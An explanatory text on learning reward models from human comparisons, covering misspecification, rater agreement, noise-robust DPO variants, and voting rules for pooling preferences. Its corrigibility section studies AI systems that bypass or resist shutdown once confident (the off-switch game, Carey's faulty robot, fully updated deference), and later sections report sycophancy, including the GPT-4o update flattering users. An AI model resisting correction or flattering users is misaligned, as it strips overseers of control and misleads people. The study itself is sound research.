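They conclude that this is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour alone. A designer could build such assumptions into a learner. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect her cards to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and suspect from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two goals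 are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. An observer could find out which goal she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she wants the same thing each time and acts sensibly on what she knows.

Modest assumptions like these make much of the lost learning possible again. The Bradley–Terry formula already assumes that people choose what they want more often than not, which rules out a user who always does the opposite. The impossibility result is therefore no reason to give up on learning from comparisons. But the assumption has to hold for the choices in the data as well as for people in general, and it fails for the user on the way to work.

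### Certainty without convergence

Misspecification means that no setting of the learner's model matches how people really choose or what they really value. It can make a learner certain without making it right. Take a user who is indifferent to length and in effect picks by tossing a coin, and the Bayesian learner that allows only a score for brevity of +1 or −1. If the learner starts with even odds, its odds after $n$ choices are

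$$\frac{P(+1)}{P(-1)}=e^{S_n},\qquad S_n=\text{brief choices}-\text{detailed choices}.$$

For a fair coin, $S_n$ is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ or $-\sqrt{n}$. After 10,000 choices, that is about 100 or −100, so the odds favour one side by about $e^{100}$ to 1, which is more than $10^{43}$ to 1.

The favoured side can still flip. If brief choices lead by 100, the lead has about a 32% chance of disappearing within the next 10,000 choices, and it is certain to disappear eventually if the choices go on forever. But the learner assumes that the user picks brief answers 73% of the time, so it calculates the chance of the lead ever disappearing as less than one in $10^{43}$. Over time the learner becomes almost certain of one answer, then of the opposite one, and the reversals tend to get further apart.

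In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that such learners concentrate their probability on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest, in KL divergence, to what actually happens. In this example, 73% and 27% are equally far from the true 50%, so the learner never settles on either hypothesis. If the user instead picked brief answers 52% of the time, +1 would be slightly closer and the learner would settle on it permanently, even though the true gap would be only 0.08.

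This mistake is easy to catch. If the learner also allowed a score of zero, then 5,050 brief and 4,950 detailed choices would favour indifference over +1 by about $e^{1151}$ to 1. Even without that option, a designer could compare the 5,050 brief choices with the roughly 7,300 that +1 predicts and the 2,700 that −1 predicts, and see that neither hypothesis fits. The odds of $e^{100}$ do not reveal the mistake, because they only compare the two hypotheses with each other.

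A reward model can also reverse a ranking even when the majority was right about every pair. Suppose A is a long and accurate answer, B is a short one with a small error, and C is a short one with a larger error. Raters can check the two short answers against each other line by line, but comparing either with the long one takes more effort, so many of those choices are close to guesses. In an example from Xing with this structure, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three figures, and with equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. It ranks B first, although most people preferred A to B, because B was chosen over C so often. More data would make these scores more precise but would not correct the order.

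Xing also gives a test for this. A single score for each answer can fit the choices exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. Here the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which add up to 2.0 and so fail the test. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of different language models, also fail by more than chance would explain. But passing the test doesn't prove that the scores are right. If people habitually choose shorter answers, each answer can get the same bonus for its length in every comparison. The log-odds then still add up to zero, and the reward model records the habit as if it were a considered preference.

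Some wrong assumptions do little harm. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot using maximum likelihood takes the same actions even if it misjudges how consistent a person's choices are, because the error only scales all the scores up or down. Leaving out something people care about does more harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models of behaviour as wrong in most applications. It lists two ways to improve them, which are adding known biases by hand and learning from data how people choose. Learning from data still requires assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because without them the learner could again explain any behaviour by any values.

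### What a learner does once it is certain

A certain learner has less reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot whose only aim is to do what a person wants, without knowing exactly what that is. It is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, where $U$ may be negative. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

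$$\Delta_{\text{wait}}=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows an action worth $U$.

A person who never errs allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. Suppose the action is worth 2 if the person wants it and −4 if not. The last column below is for a person who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

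| Robot's probability that the person wants the action | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.27 |
| 99% | 1.94 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

When the robot is 70% confident, it should wait for the person, whether that person is perfectly rational or sometimes errs. At 99%, it gains almost nothing by waiting for the perfectly rational person and does better to bypass the one who sometimes errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty left has reason to wait only for a perfectly rational person. Bypassing the person is sometimes desirable, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is certain and wrong would bypass the person for the same reason. They also show that a designer cannot simply add doubt, because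 a robot with too little confidence does less of what the person wants.

Feedback reduces this uncertainty, so a learner that works well becomes less obedient over time. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot gradually stopped following mistaken orders until it followed only the best ones. This is an improvement if the robot's model is right. When the model left out features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, while extra, irrelevant features made it obey more. Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards obedience for now, partly by giving the robot a model with more features than it seems to need.

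*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a small programming error removes a robot's incentive to follow a person's instructions. An action is worth $2-52\theta$ to the person, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases the robot's code has the wrong sign, $2+52\theta$, so the action looks better than the alternative whatever the person says. In half of those cases $\theta$ is 1 and the person loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value, which outweighs anything the robot can gain in the other cases. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty formula makes the action worth more than shutting down for either value of $\theta$, so the robot ignores an order to shut down.

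The objection known as *fully updated deference* goes further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set it out in *updated deference*. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, study the person until it knew whether they wanted the action, and then decide. In the example above, at 70%, this plan is worth 1.40, more than the 1.27 from waiting for a person who sometimes errs. Once the robot has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. A capable system would foresee this and might resist shutdown from the start. If its way of inferring values is flawed, it will pursue the wrong ones, and people will be unable to correct it.

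The obvious fixes have problems. If a designer makes the system treat human behaviour as uninformative, the system has no reason to defer to people. If the system treats some of its uncertainty as impossible to resolve, it will average over the remaining possibilities and act as though that average were a fixed goal.

In an exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replies that a system that starts from a broad enough range of possibilities should never become certain of something false. While it is unsure, he argues, it will act cautiously and ask permission, and even "keep observing" needs permission unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. Russell adds that even if the system's final values differ from the true ones by 0.1%, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.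 Yudkowsky answers that a system stops looking for evidence when more evidence would help too little to justify gathering it, which can happen long before the system is certain. By then, the average of the values it still considers possible may be far from what people value. In Yudkowsky's view, a perfect rule for learning values would make correction unnecessary, but a slightly wrong rule would produce a system that resists having the rule changed.

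According to the same article, the main question is whether the system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The example of the indifferent user partly supports Russell, since a learner that had allowed a score of zero would have avoided the mistake. But a broad range of possibilities does not help when several of them predict the same choices, as in the example of the user on the phone. The system then stays uncertain, and what it does depends on whether it still treats an attempt to stop it as new evidence about what the user wants. Carey's faulty robot does not treat it as evidence, because its model excludes the possibility that its reward formula is wrong. Russell's reply therefore works only if the range of possibilities includes errors in the learning rule, and nobody knows how to write down a range that includes all such errors.

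For this reason, some researchers want shutdown to rely on something other than uncertainty. Carey suggests making it depend on one small part of the program that engineers can verify. In the example, giving the robot a built-in rule to obey the off switch turns the expected loss into a gain of 0.9, but the loss returns if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts shutdown, even if the system hasn't learned what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses separate safety goals, including one that depends on whether the off switch still works.

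## Measuring random and systematic error in human judgments

A learner must infer people's true preferences from judgments that they made quickly and sometimes got wrong. Some of these mistakes are random, as when a rater misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button, and they average out as judgments accumulate. Others are systematic and push judgments in the same direction, as when raters favor a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. A developer can estimate random error by showing the same pair of answers to several raters and measuring how often they disagree. This doesn't work for systematic error, because raters who share a bias agree with each other.

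### How often raters agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed with each other on only about 63% of comparisons. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement.

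More recent figures vary with the task. Human raters in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Part of the disagreement arises because individuals are inconsistent. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose the same answer as before only 68% of the time when asked again three days later.

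Because two people who guess will often agree by luck, researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{a-c}{1-c},$$

where $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ the chance agreement. With two equally common choices, $c$ is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for any number of raters. Both are 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

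Ties make agreement figures hard to compare. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters judged 120 pairs and could call a tie. Their alpha was 0.47, but in 63% of their disagreements one rater had called a tie and the other had picked a side. Where both picked a side, the average kappa was 0.68, equivalent to about 84% agreement if both choices were equally common. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), Jha found that two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of the pairs in MultiPref, a public dataset with a five-point scale. That figure appears to count a tie as a separate label, so it doesn't show that experts now agree less than the contractors did in 2022.

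Filtering affects the figures even more. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the company dropped untrusted raters and kept only the three most similar of up to five ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons, also after keeping the three closest judgments and discarding pairs on which even those differed widely. By contrast, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports only 0.268 for MultiPref.

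Removing careless raters reduces random error, but keeping only the judgments that agree raises agreement even when the judgments are worthless. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always pick the same answer, so keeping the three judgments that agree most gives 100% agreement. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer3's six-point scale, but 0.89 still measures agreement in the filtered data rather than how reliably people judge answers.

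### The ceiling that agreement sets

Agreement between raters limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, and every rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If raters agree 73% of the time, $p$ is about 84%. A reward model that always picked the better answer would match a single rater's label only about 84% of the time, because the rater is wrong the other 16%.

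This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If raters instead always agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%, they still agree 73% of the time, because half of their random choices match. No method can predict a random choice correctly more than half the time, so the best possible accuracy is also 73%. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs with 73% agreement gives a ceiling between this one and the one for equally hard pairs. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a rater picks the more popular answer in pair $i$, and let $x_i=2p_i-1$. Then $2a-1$ is the average of $x_i^2$, and the ceiling is $(1+\bar x)/2$. Because every $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1, $\bar x$ is at least the average of $x_i^2$ and at most the square root of that average.

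| Raters | Agreement | Possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness, *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56% | 56–67% |
| InstructGPT, training raters | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| InstructGPT, second group | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| General questions, *TaP* | about 80% | 80–89% |

The formula also treats every disagreement as a mistake. If 84% of people want brief answers and 16% want detailed ones, two people picked at random will also agree 73% of the time, even though nobody has made an error.

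InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a training rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice did. If all pairs were equally hard and the model's errors were independent of the rater's, a match rate of 72.4% would mean that the model picked the better answer about 83% of the time. If the pairs varied a lot in difficulty, the model may already have been close to the highest match rate that the raters' disagreement allowed.

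A model can also be more reliable than the individual raters whose labels trained it, because it averages over their mistakes. Anthropic's largest reward model in 2022 matched the judgments of the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. To measure such a model properly, a developer needs several labels for each test pair. If each rater is right 84% of the time, the majority of three is right 93% of the time, as long as their mistakes are independent.

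### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose people would choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time, but a random 20% of the recorded labels come out reversed. A then wins in the data when the label is intact and people chose A, or when it is reversed and they chose B:

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74.$$

The gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.20 points to 1.05. In general, if $q$ is the true share for A and $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, the recorded share $\tilde q$ satisfies

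$$\tilde q-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the favourite does not change, but the policy depends on the size of the gap as well as its sign. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.5$, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the reference model's odds of A by 81, while a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by about 8.

This explains why some experiments find label noise almost harmless. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reversing a moderate share of labels at random barely changed the reward model's accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores higher. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free labels. The scaling trend kept its shape, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that more data is needed for the trend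 to emerge clearly when labels are noisy.

Real disagreements may harm reward models more than random label flips. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial cues such as text format.

### Correcting for random flips

If the flip rate is known, a developer can undo the shrinkage on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this with a modified loss. Let $L$ be the ordinary DPO loss for the label as recorded, and $L'$ the loss for the same label reversed. Their method, rDPO, minimises

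$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L-\varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At a flip rate of 20%, this is $1.33L-0.33L'$. The true preference gets a weight of 1.33 in the 80% of cases where the label is not flipped and −0.33 in the other 20%, so its average weight is 1. The false preference gets −0.33 in 80% of cases and 1.33 in 20%, so its average weight is zero.

An older method called conservative DPO, or cDPO, adds the reversed loss where rDPO subtracts it. This keeps the policy from becoming too sure of any single label, but it shrinks the gap a second time. For a true preference of 90% and a flip rate of 20%, the three losses lead to these results:

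| Loss | Learned preference for A | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 64% | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 90% | 2.20 |

The correction requires more data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan prove an upper bound on the error proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, $d$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. To keep that bound the same as with clean labels, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

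They tested the method on film reviews, using a separate model to score how positive each review was, so the true preferences were known. They reversed 40% of the labels and trained a small language model, GPT-2 Large, for 1,000 steps. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, cDPO reached 0.83, and rDPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. With a separate reward model, the corrected loss scored 0.94 and the ordinary one 0.78. The flip rate in real dialogues was unknown, so they tried several values and got the best results with 10%.

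A single flip rate treats every label with the same suspicion. Newer methods try to work out which labels are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means that training trusts the label, one half means that it ignores the label, and 0 means that it reverses it. The method, RW-DPO, works in a loop:

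1. It trains a policy by ordinary DPO and sets every weight to 1.
2. It looks for labels that the policy's own scores strongly contradict, and lowers their weights.
3. It continues training with the new weights, then goes back to step 2.

Luo and colleagues reversed between 10% and 30% of about 20,000 labels and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. An automated judge compared this model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a score of 50% means the two are equally good. The table includes a rival method, *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates whether each pair's label is right or reversed, or whether the pair is really a tie.

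| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Noise clearly hurts ordinary DPO here. As the arithmetic predicts, cDPO makes things worse, while rDPO recovers only part of the lost performance even though it was given the true flip rate. Surprisingly, the two newer methods beat a model trained on unflipped labels. One possible reason is that the unflipped labels also contain mistakes. *PLC-DPO* checked 8,000 supposedly clean pairs from the same dataset and found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels.

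Much of the new methods' gain may come from fitting surprising labels less strongly, whether or not those labels are wrong. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did equally well, yet RW-DPO lowered the weight of only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the intact ones. Luo and colleagues also calculated that PLC-DPO's corrections hit reversed labels no more often than chance, although its flip estimates were moderately informative in PLC-DPO's own tests.

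There is also a limit to what any such method can detect from one label per pair. Suppose the learner already knows the true gap $d$ and, before seeing the label, considers a flip as likely as not. Luo and colleagues prove that its chance of misjudging whether the label is reversed is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

For a user who picks brief answers three times in four, the error rate is 25%. When that user's label favours the detailed answer, it may be a mistake or one of the expected one-in-four choices, and a single label isn't enough to determine which. When the two answers' scores differ by three points, the error rate falls to about 5%. For close pairs, only more information, such as a second judgment, can reduce the error.

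### Errors that all raters share

Flips are not random if they depend on what the answers contain. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on features of the pair, such as the length of the answers, and found that DPO's performance dropped quickly while methods designed for noise held up moderately well.

A simulation by Luo and colleagues suggests that such methods can correct little of the error. They tied the label flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as raters might reward length for its own sake. They then measured the angle between the learned and true weights, which shows how far the learner misjudges the relative importance of each feature. The angle was 0.59 for ordinary DPO, 0.57 for RW-DPO, and 0.15 for a learner with the correct labels. RW-DPO, the best correction, therefore removed only about a twentieth of the error that the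 bad labels had caused.

Random flips in raters' choices shrink the measured gap between two answers, but a shared bias shifts it and can reverse it. Suppose a cautious answer is truly better than a confident one by 0.5 points, but raters add one point for a confident tone. The measured gap is then 0.5 points in favour of the worse answer, and raters choose it 62% of the time. Collecting more comparisons will not correct this.

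Raters at Anthropic in 2022 made mistakes of this kind. The company told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. The reward models learned the same preferences. In one test, they strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate explanation of how US presidential elections work to an assistant's admission that it couldn't explain them. Researchers had written that example by hand, so it differed from the models' training data, but it was one of three confident mistakes the models made in the test, and in all three they favored polish over honesty.

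*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. An assistant may repeat a user's opinion, drop a correct answer when the user asks "are you sure?", or rate a poem more highly when the user claims to have written it. In 2022 Anthropic researchers found that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that larger models did so more. The following year they traced the problem to the preference data. Human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one, and reward models trained on their judgments sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher too.

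Careful instructions may reduce the influence of style and flattery on raters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) required raters to explain their choices and used a language model to sort the explanations. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors, which the paper credits to guidance that told raters to focus on substance. These figures may understate the effect of flattery, since people may not notice that it has swayed them and are unlikely to write it down if they do. HelpSteer's raters also judged answers to other people's questions, so the assistant had little chance to flatter them. Lambert considers having one person write the question and another judge the answers, but notes that this is impractical in a conversation, where the writer has to see an answer before continuing. Lambert also describes a bias towards long or heavily formatted answers as easier to find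 and correct than sycophancy.

To detect a systematic error, a developer needs something to compare the raters with, or a change that should not affect their judgments. Swapping the order of the two answers is the simplest such change. On HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to 3, the average preference was −0.003, so its raters hardly favoured either position. In tests by Jha, three AI judges did much worse, reversing their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order changed. Developers can also pad an answer with empty sentences or make its tone more confident without changing the facts.

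Comparing two groups of raters can also reveal errors that agreement within each group hides. MultiPref has labels from two crowdworkers and two experts for every pair. Jha found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. Unless the groups want different things, both members of at least one group were wrong on each of those pairs. The three AI judges sided with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by four to seven percentage points. AI judges in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate, but if they share the crowdworkers' mistakes, this consistency only makes those mistakes harder to detect.

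### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of systematic error in live feedback is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In one widely shared conversation, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication.

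OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the GPT‑4o update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little thought about how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. The update added another signal, based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

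That signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update's other changes included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

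An invented example shows how this can happen without any single signal being badly wrong. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and two points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a share $w$ of the total weight, flattery gains

$$-(1-w)+2w=3w-1$$

points. At a weight of 30% honesty still wins by 0.1 points, but at 40% flattery wins by 0.2, and training then pushes the policy towards flattery everywhere the same pattern holds. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

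Three kinds of checks could have stopped the release. The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the testers' impressions, and it released the model based on the test results.

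The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they shared the bias of the signal that had helped cause the problem and were not an independent check. If users reward flattery in training, they will also reward it in a test. A larger test would have measured the same preference more precisely and made the case for release look stronger. The testers' vague unease was more informative because they were comparing the model with the Model Spec, not with what they enjoyed hearing.

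OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release. For training, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This should help when people come to regret acting on flattery, but it will not help when they never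 find out that the advice was bad, because their long-term satisfaction then contains the same error as their thumbs-up.

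## Deciding what to learn when raters disagree

Raters who want different things can disagree without anyone making a mistake. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so training has to combine the raters' judgments into one ranking. The usual loss function does this by a fixed rule, which the developer may not know.

### How much people differ

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked to 21 language models, and the instructions steered many conversations towards the participants' values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". In the US sample, people chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when it was on offer, while picking at random from four models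 would give 25%. Popularity also varied by region. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

Participants agreed more about the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness than about the importance of value alignment. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the first three at 86 to 89 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15, and value alignment at 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

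Each participant held their own conversations, so some of the variation comes from people asking different things. Kirk and colleagues found that differences remained among people who had asked the same question, such as whether God exists, but those groups were small. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by showing many people the same answers. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday questions. Each question had two answers that reflected opposite values, one balanced answer and one default answer from a Llama model. In every country, preferences spread widely on both sides of the balanced answer. The researchers chose answers that differed, so the survey shows that people disagree when given a real choice, but not how often they disagree about ordinary answers.

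Raters' disagreement may not show when they compare answers a model produces in the usual way. The survey team also put the questions to 21 language models, whose English answers leaned secular and individualistic and matched only 41% of participants' preferences. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. If someone mourning a death wants a religious reply but every candidate is secular, comparing the candidates can't reveal that preference. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. The team then used this method to build the Community Alignment data set, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of its questions.

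*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimated each person's preferences separately, for 2,387 of these annotators and for people judging trolley problems, kidney allocation and food donations. In the Community Alignment and trolley data, people wanted opposite things. On kidneys and food, they mostly wanted the same things but differed in how strongly.

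Averages can hide such splits. Jha's experts and crowdworkers sometimes chose opposite winners, yet their judgments produced identical rankings of six language models. Jha estimates that with ten models, there is an 86% chance that the two groups would have ranked at least one differently. A reward model trains on the individual comparisons, so matching rankings of a few models are weak evidence that it would learn the same scores from either group.

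### What a single reward model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule from the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. The proof, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, starts from the point where training stops changing the scores. There, for every answer $y$,

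$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big],$$

where $z$ is a random answer from those in the comparisons. The left side is the Borda count, the average share of people who prefer $y$. The right side is the average that the model predicts, and it rises with the score $r(y)$ in the same way for every answer. The answer with the higher score must therefore have the higher Borda count. This assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score.

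Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the shares are:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to B, but B has the highest total. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and zero for C. They predict that people choose B over A 58% of the time, but 60% choose A. If the developer drops C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins.

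The ranking can also reverse between rounds. Suppose the developer draws both answers in each comparison at random from the current policy, and C makes up a share $c$ of its outputs. The Borda count of A then exceeds that of B by $0.1-0.5c$, so A ranks higher only if C makes up less than 20% of the outputs. A policy that starts by producing each answer equally often will learn to favour B. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.5$, its next version produces B 63% of the time, A 34% and C 3%. If the developer then trains a new reward model only on comparisons of these outputs, that model will rank A first. From the estimates alone, this reversal would look like preference drift, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

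Paraphrases cause the same problem. If a model generates many versions of C, they raise B's score without adding information about A and B. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, though a developer must first decide how to measure similarity.

B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours this kind of compromise. Critics reply that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. The more serious problem in this example is that the choice between A and B depends on how often people see C, which nobody ranks first.

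Developers can change the rule without noticing. Many take a majority vote on each pair before training, which discards the size of the majority. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win, and answer A beats answer B whether or not answer C is present. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the ranking also respects majorities when a single person labels each pair.

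Neither rule measures how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 1 point to the 20% who need it and −0.1 points to everyone else. Including it raises average welfare by 0.12 points, but 80% of raters vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average welfare from such comparisons, no matter how many it uses. The ranking matches average welfare if individual differences follow the same distribution for every answer, which is clearly false for the grant.

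### Voting cycles

Some groups have no majority favourite. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, known as a *Condorcet cycle*. A process that always switches to the answer that a majority prefers to the current one will move from A to C to B and back to A without ever settling.

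A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison gives all three answers the same score, because each has a Borda total of 1. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although raters actually split two to one. Retraining on the current policy's outputs can restart the cycle. If most outputs are A, C wins most of its comparisons and gets the highest score in the next round.

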